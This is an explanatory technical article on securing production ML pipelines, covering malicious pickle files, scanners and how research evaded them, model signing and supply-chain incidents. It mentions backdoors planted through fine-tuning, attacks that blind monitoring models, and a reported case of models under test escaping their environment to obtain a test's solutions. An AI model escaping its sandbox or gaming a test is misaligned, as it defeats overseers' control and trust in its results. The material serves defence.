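# Securing and Monitoring Generative Models and Discriminators in Production

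## Generative models, discriminators and the pipeline around them

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new text, images, audio or other data. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts to bring a model's outputs close to the desired ones. A discriminator is a model that scores whether an item is real or generated. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "discriminative" more broadly for any method that learns to tell classes apart, which would include a spam filter. Some discriminators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate data while a second learns to tell that data from real data. Others are trained on existing collections of real and generated items.

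Companies run both generative models and discriminators in production. A discriminator can serve as a monitoring tool, for instance when a platform uses one to flag generated images among its uploads. Like the generative model, it is also a set of weights in a file, and an attacker can steal it, swap it or corrupt its training data. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes one such attack on monitoring models in general. An attacker feeds crafted events into the monitored system, the monitoring model retrains on them, and it gradually learns to ignore the attacker's later activity.

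### One model version, from training to monitoring

A company that wants to put a text model into service will probably start from a pretrained one, perhaps from a public hub such as Hugging Face, because training a large model from scratch is expensive. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of its own data. At this stage the company stores training data, training code and checkpoints, which are periodic saves of the weights that let training resume after a hardware failure. Data engineers and data scientists can change all of these, and whoever published the pretrained model has already shaped the result. Some changes are hard to detect. In one OpenSSF scenario, an attacker edits the configuration file that sets how much data comes from each source, changing an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully checked source. Every record in both sources has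 already passed validation, so the standard checks may not detect the change.

When training ends, the team picks a checkpoint, usually the latest but sometimes an earlier one that scored better, and moves it to the model repository, the store of versioned model files. The file often changes format on the way because, according to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a checkpoint typically holds only numbers, while the machines that will run the model also need a description of its architecture, so the two are packaged together. Anyone with write access to the repository can alter that package, as can any conversion service that handles it. Google advises treating models as programs because nobody can work out what a model does by reading its weights. The next step in the pipeline does not verify that the name and version number still point to the file the training team produced.

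That next step is the release gate, the checks a version must pass before it may enter production. The company now also stores test data, test code and results, which test engineers and data scientists can change. If an attacker poisons the test data, a bad model can pass. Even without tampering, a pass shows only how the model did on the tests the company chose to run, because the common machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often has. NIST describes most defences as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work.

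A serving engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or Triton, then loads the model and answers requests. The gate's check protects the engine only if the engine loads the exact file that was checked. OpenSSF describes a scenario in which an insider swaps a verified model for a compromised one just before the push to production, and the automated deployment continues as normal. The model file is also only part of what runs. Google points out that the operator downloads the machine-learning framework separately, from a package manager, so the framework's maintainers can change the running system without touching the weights. Serving also accumulates sensitive data, because many applications log prompts, which can be much longer than ordinary web queries and may contain emails or source code.

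Monitoring is the last step in the pipeline. Staff use telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that a running system records) to decide when to retrain the model or roll back to an older version. They assume that these records are complete and describe the approved model. An attacker can undermine monitoring without breaking into the system. OpenSSF describes one attacker who sends harmless but statistically odd inputs until the operations team stops taking the alerts seriously, and another who sends so many queries that the monitoring system drops records. Where a company retrains automatically on production data, monitoring also feeds the first step of the pipeline, so an attacker who slowly manipulates live traffic can affect the next version's weights.

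OpenSSF divides this lifecycle into nine stages and lists supply-chain attacks, which arrive through a third-party component or a tampered file, at eight of them. It assigns responsibility to a security engineer at all nine stages and to the same machine-learning engineer at the last five, from automated building and testing through to monitoring. This is realistic staffing for a small team, but it means that one stolen account could be enough to change a model, deploy it and turn off its monitoring alerts, unless the company deliberately splits those permissions.

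### The attackers and their aims

An attacker who is an outside user has the least access. They can send requests and read answers, which NIST calls query access. That is enough for model extraction, where the attacker queries a model at scale and trains a copy on the answers. It may also be enough to find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Against a discriminator, the attacker can submit variants of a fake until one scores as real. Google recommends authentication and query rate limits, which make these attacks slower and more expensive.

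Attackers can publish a malicious file and wait for others to run it. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in May 2026, describes one such case. The repository imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copying its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable estimate of the number of victims, and popularity is a poor basis for choosing a model.

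Insiders already have the permissions that other attackers must steal. OpenSSF's examples include an employee who fine-tunes a model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears (a backdoor), and one who replaces the weights shortly before a scheduled retraining. These examples are hypothetical, so they show what insider access would permit but not how often insiders abuse it.

One documented supplier compromise involved LiteLLM, which makes a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests on to various model providers. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version that stole credentials and loaded tools for running an attacker's commands. A customer who checked only for a valid LiteLLM signature would have found nothing wrong. It was the second such compromise in a year. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff,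 2026) describes two compromised versions that stayed online for about 40 minutes on March 24. The company hardened its systems after March but says this did not prevent the October attack.

The newest kind of attacker is a model under test that acts outside its task. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained the test's solutions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine, and the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

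These attackers want to do one or more of the following: run code on somebody else's machine, take data, take weights, change how a model behaves, or get fake content past a discriminator. NIST sorts attacks by the property they violate. It classes stolen data and weights as privacy compromises, and changed behaviour and missed fakes as integrity violations. Running code on the host doesn't fit naturally into these categories, because NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. This division is reasonable for research but fits the incidents of 2026 poorly, because the fake repository, LiteLLM's October release and the escaped test models all depended on running code where it should not have run. A company that planned its defences only from a list of machine-learning attacks would not have been prepared for any of these incidents.

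### The Databricks inventory

A broader list comes from Databricks, a company that sells a data and AI platform. Version 3.0 of its AI Security Framework names 13 components of an AI system, 97 risks and 73 controls. Twelve of the components follow the pipeline fairly closely:

- data: raw data, data preparation, datasets, and a catalogue that governs them
- models: algorithms, evaluation, the models themselves, and model management
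- serving: requests with the infrastructure that handles them, and responses with their logs and monitoring
- operations: the machine-learning workflow as a whole, and the security of the platform underneath

This version adds a thirteenth component, agentic AI, which covers models that plan, call tools and act on a user's behalf. It accounts for 35 of the 97 risks. Of these, 15 concern the agent's core, such as its memory and planning, and the other 20 concern how it connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so.

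Databricks illustrates the added danger with a company agent that can query both a sales database and a restricted personnel database. An employee with ordinary access asks about revenue trends and how executive pay affects margins. To answer, the agent queries both databases and returns pay data that the employee has no right to see. The leak involves no software bug. It requires three conditions at once: the agent has wider permissions than the person asking, it acts without a human checkpoint, and nobody checks the request against what that person may see. Monitoring therefore has to record which tools the agent called and on whose authority, as well as its final answers.

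A vendor wrote this framework, and its influence shows in places, such as an 18-page appendix about the vendor's own platform. The total of 97 is a count of entries, not a measure of danger, and the agentic component may hold more than a third of them partly because the framework divides it more finely. Discriminators have no component of their own, so readers have to look under both models and monitoring. The list is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked part of its system, but much less useful for deciding what to fix first.

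### Thresholds, error rates and the base rate

To turn a discriminator's score into an alarm, somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item as generated. The true positive rate is the share of generated items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold catches more generated items but also flags more real ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds.

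Neither rate reveals how many alarms will be right. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all items that really are generated. Take a platform that receives one million items a day, 1% of them generated, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Generated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
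| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

About half of the alarms are wrong (51%), although the detector makes a mistake on only 1% of real items. There are 99 times as many real items as generated ones, and 1% of a very large group is still a lot of items. With *t* for the true positive rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

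The share of the same detector's alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of items that are generated. If 10% of items are generated, 91% of its alarms are correct, but if 0.1% are, fewer than 9% are correct. As a rough rule, when a detector catches nearly all fakes and the base rate is about as low as the false positive rate, around half its alarms are false. The ROC curve doesn't show this because it is the same at every base rate.

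A stricter threshold can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the true positive rate to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The platform then gets 8,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones a day, so 89% are right, but it misses 2,000 fakes a day instead of 500. The stricter setting is easy to defend if an alarm deletes someone's work, but the looser one may be better if an alarm only sends the item to a second check.

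In live use, nobody knows the base rate, so operators have to infer it from the alarms. With the original settings, the detector flags 1.94% of items. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), gives the correct 1%. This works only while both rates stay as they were in testing. If a new phone camera processes photographs in an unfamiliar way and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the detector flags 2.93% of items, and the same calculation puts the generated share at just over 2%. The operator would conclude that the share of fakes had doubled, although it had not changed.

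## Malicious model files and the scanners that look for them

Opening a model file from a public hub can run code that its publisher put in the file. The main reason is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, adopted pickle as its standard format in 2018.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. The machine keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, adding and removing them at the top. To load a file, it works through the instructions in order:

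1. One instruction names a function and the Python module that contains it.
2. The loader imports that function and puts it on the stack.
3. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack.
4. Another instruction calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.
5. At the final instruction, the loader returns the top object as the finished model.

The function call has a legitimate purpose, because stored values alone cannot always rebuild an object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that calls its own function to read a model's weights from a separate file. However, the loader does not check that the named function has anything to do with models. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the loader will call it. This happens before the model answers any requests, and the model may work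 normally afterwards.

Besides the instructions for importing and calling functions, pickle has some that modify existing objects, including objects outside the model (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DITTO*). These are also risky because an attacker can use them to change what a later, harmless-looking import refers to, so that the dangerous function's name never appears where a scanner would look for it.

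### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a format that cannot run code. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 MB, which describes each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instructions for importing or calling anything. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an outside security review and reports that safetensors files load around 100 times faster than pickle on an ordinary processor. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers.

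Files other than the weights can also contain malware. In the fake OpenAI "privacy-filter" repository of May 2026, the malware was in a loader script, and the page told users to run that script, or a Windows batch file, directly. According to HiddenLayer, the script first printed fake training output to look like a genuine loader. It then called a function, named to look like a checksum test, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. This let the attackers change the malware without editing the repository. The program that the script finally installed collected passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

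HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Five had names that included GGUF, a language model format that, like safetensors, stores data and not instructions. A safe weight format would not have protected anyone who ran the script. The 244,000 downloads, a count HiddenLayer considers inflated, do not show how many people ran it, because downloading alone did not start the malware. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

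Publishers of new architectures often include Python files that define the model. The loading library runs these files when it builds the model, so their code can run without the user starting a script. A tool that inspects only pickle instructions will not detect malicious code in these files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this custom code and developers' concerns about it.

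Chat templates are easier to overlook because they look like text. A template arranges an application's messages before the model processes them. Publishers write templates in a small language called Jinja, and software that renders them without restrictions can let them run arbitrary Python. SGLang had this flaw (CVE-2026-5760). An attacker could publish a GGUF file with a malicious template. If a company loaded the file, the code ran when a request reached SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance.

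CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recommended rendering templates in a sandbox. SGLang's maintainers had not responded to it when it published its note in April 2026. A fix seems to have followed, since Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News places the flaw in the same class as one in the Python package llama_cpp_python in 2024 and another in vLLM in 2025. Three projects made the same mistake in about two years, probably because developers treat templates as harmless data.

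vLLM's CVE-2026-41523 involved a configuration file instead. The file names an activation function, a small mathematical step inside the network, and vLLM loads whatever function it names. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026), the only restriction on that name was an assert statement, a kind of check that Python skips in its optimised mode. On a server running in that mode, a malicious model could execute code. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives 0.22.0 as the fixed version. The flaw affects fewer servers than SGLang's, and its severity score is lower, at 7.5 out of 10 against 9.8.

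### Three ways to check a pickle file

Static scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them. They list the functions the file would import and compare the names with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two. This method is safe for whoever runs the scan, but a function's name is weak evidence of whether a file is malicious. Python's libraries contain many functions that pass their arguments on to a dangerous one, and no denylist covers them all. Allowlists cause false alarms because legitimate models often import unusual functions. A static scanner must also find the pickle instructions before it can read them, and frameworks can unpack some archives that scanners cannot.

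Dynamic scanners load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. ModelTracer, for example, raises an alarm if loading starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions, regardless of the name of the function that does it. But the scanner observes only one run, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine. ModelTracer also ignores ordinary reading and writing of files, so it can miss a model that only reads a password file.

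Restricted loaders replace the standard unpickler with one that blocks any function outside an allowlist, without classifying the file as safe or malicious. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. A restricted loader can stop an attack that nobody has seen before if the attack depends on an unlisted function. However, this protection relies on each allowed name still referring to the genuine function.

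The main drawback of restricted loaders is that they reject benign models. Kellas and colleagues found that, of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained at least one model the weights-only loader would reject. Some libraries, including flair for language processing and NVIDIA's NeMo, therefore turn the restriction off in their own code. Users of these libraries may wrongly believe that PyTorch's default protects them.

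### How often attacks get through

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested four static scanners, two open-source and two running on Hugging Face. They traced how five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data and found 22 distinct paths, which differ in how they archive or compress the data. They put an easily recognised attack in each, and all four scanners missed 19 of the 22. They also built nine malformed files to make scanners stop with an error, and seven of these evaded all four.

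For the third test, Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three common packages for functions that wrap a dangerous operation. They used a program to trace data flow and a language model to write and correct test attacks, and found 133 usable functions. The best scanner, from the security company Protect AI, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. The language model produced 104 of the 133 without manual help, so attackers can probably find new functions faster than maintainers can add them to a denylist.

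In response to these findings, Protect AI upgraded its scanner, and Keras closed one loading path. The maintainers of TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, considered another path an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo but postponed fixing a second for a year because it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". Liu and colleagues recommend that hubs keep updating their scanners, that publishers move to safetensors, and that users add allowlist-based tools, although they doubt many users will accept the extra work.

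Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) also examined allowlists in *ShadowPickle*. They designed three attacks. One uses a public Python package that can run commands, another uses a module shipped with the model, and the third replaces a trusted standard module with an altered copy. They inserted each attack into 1,000 popular text-generation models and ran five open-source tools on the resulting 3,000 files and on 3,000 benign models. They also uploaded sample models to four hubs, including Hugging Face, where five more scanners checked them.

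The replaced-module attack was the strongest, evading 63% of the open-source tests, but results varied widely between tools. PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 1,000 files, Fickling caught all of them, ModelTracer caught 821, and the weights-only loader caught 39. The loader caught those 39 by accident, and a small change to the attack reduced the number to zero. The other two attacks evaded 42% and 41% of the tests. On Hugging Face, none of the five scanners flagged the strongest attack, although the hub's version of PickleScan marked the other two as suspicious.

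The results from the other hubs mean less because OpenCSG did not run its scanner on the uploads, and GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for model files. The strongest attack requires the victim to install the attacker's package, which already puts hostile code on the machine. Pradhan and colleagues found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories included a standard file listing packages to install. The attack does exploit a gap in allowlists, but it also depends on an ordinary malicious package, so a company that controls which packages its servers may install would block much of it.

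Pradhan and colleagues propose that tools check whether a standard module comes from the folder for third-party packages, where it should never be. With this check, the weights-only loader caught all 3,000 malicious files without rejecting more benign models than before. They also advise hubs to scan package lists and to search public packages for functions that can run commands.

### A loading policy for each library

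Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to keep the protection of a restricted loader while rejecting fewer benign models. PickleBall derives a separate allowlist for each library from its source code, because a single allowlist for all models will be too narrow for some libraries. It starts with the class that defines the model, then adds the types of that class's attributes, the types of their attributes, and so on. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding its instances, PickleBall allows that function too.

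PickleBall produces one list of what a file may import and another of what it may call. For most of the tested libraries, the first had between 750 and 1,100 entries and the second about 61. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the model tries to use it. This helps with harmless models that contain leftover training data.

PickleBall was tested on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. It blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, compared with 62.3% for the weights-only loader. It took a median of 14 seconds to derive a policy and added about 2% to loading time. Of the 51 benign models that failed to load, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library, partly because their files use inconsistent names for the same functions. These failures suggest that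 most libraries are already manageable and that a few maintainers could fix much of the problem.

Kellas and colleagues had to adjust the source code of five libraries by hand before they could analyse it with PickleBall. An attacker might also combine functions that PickleBall permits into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack. PickleBall assumes that the library on the user's machine is genuine, and ShadowPickle's strongest attack breaks that assumption. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests because preparing its policies takes manual work.

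The table compares the two teams' results, with the PickleBall test in the first pair of columns and the ShadowPickle test in the second. For restricted loaders, a false alarm is a benign model that failed to load.

| Tool | Type | Missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Missed, of 3,000 | False alarms, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | static | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | static | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
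| Fickling | static | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | dynamic | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall | restricted loader | 0 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

No tool has a low number in every column. Results also depend heavily on the test set. ModelTracer missed almost half the attacks in one test and about a tenth in the other. PickleScan raised no false alarms, but Pradhan and colleagues made this easier by choosing benign models that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged.

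### False alarms and missing verdicts

Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 25% of a less favourable sample of 706 benign models. They also collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. Hugging Face labelled 5,840 files safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe, but Qin and colleagues count all 21 files labelled unsafe among their benign models. Users will soon learn to ignore a caution label that appears on a third of files.

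Fickling had zero misses, but it also flagged 94% of the benign models in the ShadowPickle test. Pradhan and colleagues added PyTorch's approved functions to its allowlist, which reduced this only to 79%, though most of the remaining alarms then had a lower severity.

Some scanners often give no verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three static scanners on 135 groups of artificial files with known contents. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 groups and failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A release gate that relied on ModelScan and treated an unfinished scan as "no threat found" would have let those 48 groups through. The other two scanners, ModelAudit and Fickling, caught all 48, but ModelAudit also flagged 92% of the benign groups, and Fickling flagged every benign group it could judge. Many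 of the benign files deliberately contained unusual constructions, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary models.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, raises far fewer false alarms. It simulates the pickle machine without running dangerous operations, then judges each function by its name and by how the file uses it. On 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it missed no attack and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. The researchers assembled this test set themselves, so the scanner still needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

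Even a false positive rate of 0.7% is high for a large hub, because malicious models are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a scan of 77,974 Hugging Face models that flagged 23 as suspicious. If those 23 and no others were malicious, a scan at DITTO's rate would raise about 550 false alarms, and only 4% of all alarms would be correct. At PickleScan's rate of 25%, there would be more than 19,000 false alarms. A hub would need staff or a second tool to review DITTO's alarms, while a company that imports a few dozen models a year could easily check any alarms by hand.

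### Better scanners or no pickle

The case for better scanning is that pickle will remain in use for years. It can store almost any Python object, whereas safetensors stores only tensors, and some libraries need to store other objects. Even developers who store weights as safetensors often keep pickle for other files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

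The argument for abandoning pickle is that scanners have to recognise every attack, while a format without instructions removes this route of attack altogether. Scanner updates have been slow to close known gaps. Pradhan and colleagues tested several tools on 57 models based on the wrapper functions that Liu and colleagues had disclosed. A newer version of PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, while Fickling and the weights-only loader caught all 57.

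Estimates of how far the move away from pickle has gone vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used pickle in 2023.
- *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* cites an older figure of 6.6% for safetensors adoption.
- Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025.
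- Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

The 9.3% covers only new repositories, while the 44.9% covers repositories of every age, so the two figures cannot be used to measure how much pickle use fell over the year. Some of the other 90.7% of new repositories use GGUF or another format rather than safetensors. Probably, most publishers of popular new models have stopped using pickle, while many older pickle files remain in circulation. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of these went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and the counts do not show which file people loaded.

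Software is also moving toward safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library support the format directly. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the hub's default format and says work is under way to let PyTorch use it for saving models. If PyTorch made it the default, far fewer developers would produce pickle files by accident.

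A company running its own models has a stronger case for abandoning pickle than a hub does, because it does not have to accept every format its users upload. It can admit only safetensors or GGUF weights to its private registry and convert any model that exists only as pickle, using a restricted loader on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access. Signing the converted file can then help later stages confirm that they are loading the same one. Conversion does not make the repository's scripts, custom code, templates or configuration files safe, so the company should review these as it would any other untrusted code.

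## Signatures, names and permissions in model repositories

After a company has checked a model and converted it to a safe format, it can use a digital signature to confirm, even months later, that its servers are loading the same files. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files have not changed since. OpenSSF has published a standard for signing models in any file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe its design in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

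### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered units that the model reads. Signing each file separately would leave a gap. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, someone could then combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together. OMS therefore uses one signature for the whole set:

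1. The signing program computes a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one separate file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
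5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the two sets of hashes.

In this example, a publisher signs a three-file model that screens requests. An attacker then edits the tokenizer to swap the numbers for "allow" and "deny", so the model reads each word as the other. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

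| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1… | 4be1… | yes |
| model.safetensors | 90c7… | 90c7… | yes |
| tokenizer.json | a25d… | 7f13… | no |

Verification fails for the whole model, although a check of the weights alone would have passed. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. If the attacker also signed the altered manifest, every hash and the signature would be valid, and only the signer's identity would be wrong. A release gate must require a particular signer, because a gate that accepts any valid signature would let this model through.

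Added files matter as much as changed ones, because a Python script placed beside signed weights may run when the model loads. OMS verification normally fails if it finds a file not in the manifest. However, Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the main signing tool, lists an option in version 1.1.0 to ignore unsigned files, and a release gate should leave that option off.

The same change log describes a more basic failure. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report success after verification had failed and return the exit code that tells other programs to continue. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.1. A similar flaw was later found in gitsign, a tool for signing code changes. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44310* (2026), a malformed signature made gitsign crash, but it still returned the success code. A gate with such a bug would log only passes. The operator can expose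 the bug by regularly submitting a model that should fail. Red Hat's demonstration creates such a model by deleting the configuration file from a signed one.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

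### Publisher-held keys and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose their signing key. One option is a long-lived private key, with the matching public key distributed to users in a certificate. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name on their own machine, which leaves no trace in the publisher's systems. The theft might not be discovered until somebody finds a signed model that matches no entry in the publisher's release records.

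Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and an automated training job can identify itself in a similar way. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a signing key, and records the signing in a public, append-only log. The signature file includes proof that the log contains the entry, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for training pipelines.

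The main advantage is that nobody can use the publisher's identity without creating a public record. But somebody has to read that record, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to watch the log for their own identity. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warned that even then, an attacker could use a rogue signature well before anyone checks. The log is more useful for discovering misuse than for preventing it. A company can run a private Sigstore service to keep its signing activity confidential, but then nobody outside the company can notice a suspicious entry.

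### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the named identity or key signed this exact set of files, and that the files have not changed since. It does not prove that the model is safe, because a publisher that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored weights.

A signature also does not prove that the signer's own systems were secure. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious package files with valid signatures under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, the attacker proposed a code change, and a misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's permissions. This code planted files in a build cache, which the release workflow later reused. The planted code read the release workflow's login token from memory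 and used it to publish the packages. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The signed records correctly listed TanStack's repository, workflow and branch, so even a customer who required packages to come from the expected builder would have accepted the malicious ones. The build history, however, showed that both workflow runs that published them had failed. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

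SLSA's third build level would have blocked the route through the cache. It requires the build platform to prevent builds from altering each other's caches or accessing signing credentials. The standard setup of npm, the JavaScript package service, meets only the second level, which verifies where a package came from but does not require this isolation. A company that trains models on shared build machines should check which level its platform meets, since a "level 3" label on TanStack's packages was wrong.

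### Signed weights and the files people run

Another way to catch a compromised build is for an independent party to repeat it on clean machines and compare the results. This is harder for models than for ordinary software. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. A third party usually makes this version and can sign the file, but the signature does not show that the file came from the original developer's weights.

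Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable weight files. None recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion with confidence, although the original weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148. Build details are missing partly because the format has no field for them. The finding covers only what publishers disclose, and some of the files can be rebuilt by trial and error.

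Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. They then supplied two missing details: the precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor, and whether the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into a single step, which rounds slightly differently. With these, they reproduced seven files on an x86 processor and five on an Arm one. Turning off this merging removed most of the differences between the two kinds of processor. In the one model they checked, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error.

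Publishers could make many quantized models verifiable by recording a few conversion settings and supplying the calibration file, which guides the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. With the original file and settings, a mismatch between the published model and a rebuilt copy would reveal tampering during conversion. This check would not detect an attack in which somebody designs the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, because an untampered conversion would produce the same harmful model.

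### Maturity levels and adoption

CoSAI's September 2025 guidance sorts signing into three levels. At level 1, the publisher signs a model as a single package, which ties its contents to an identity. At level 2, signatures also link a model to its sources, so that a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model. At level 3, publishers add signed statements about how they built the model and how it performed, which customers' systems use to accept or reject models automatically. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that level 2 will be difficult for quantized models, because a link to the original weights can't be verified unless someone can repeat the conversion.

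Adoption so far is mostly at level 1:

- NVIDIA has signed every model that it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that signing happens just before publication, so the signature does not cover tampering at earlier stages. Its instructions have users download the certificate from NGC as well. Customers should keep their own copy, because an attacker who controlled the catalogue might otherwise replace the model, signature and certificate together.
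- Kaggle, Google's data science platform, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity, and access controls determine who may sign for an organisation.
- On Hugging Face, publishers can add signatures themselves. In April 2025, Red Hat still listed integration with the hub as a future possibility. IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking its signed Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

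Signing a model at upload is convenient, but it doesn't protect against someone who changes the model between training and upload. To detect such a change, the company needs a hash taken at the end of the training run to compare with the hash of the uploaded file.

### Names that lead to the wrong model

A signature check is of little use if the user requests the wrong model and accepts any signer. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Attackers can register an account name that resembles a well-known company's, which Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* calls namesquatting. The fake privacy-filter repository of May 2026 also relied on users mistaking it for OpenAI's. A company can detect lookalikes by comparing its download log with its own list of approved account names.

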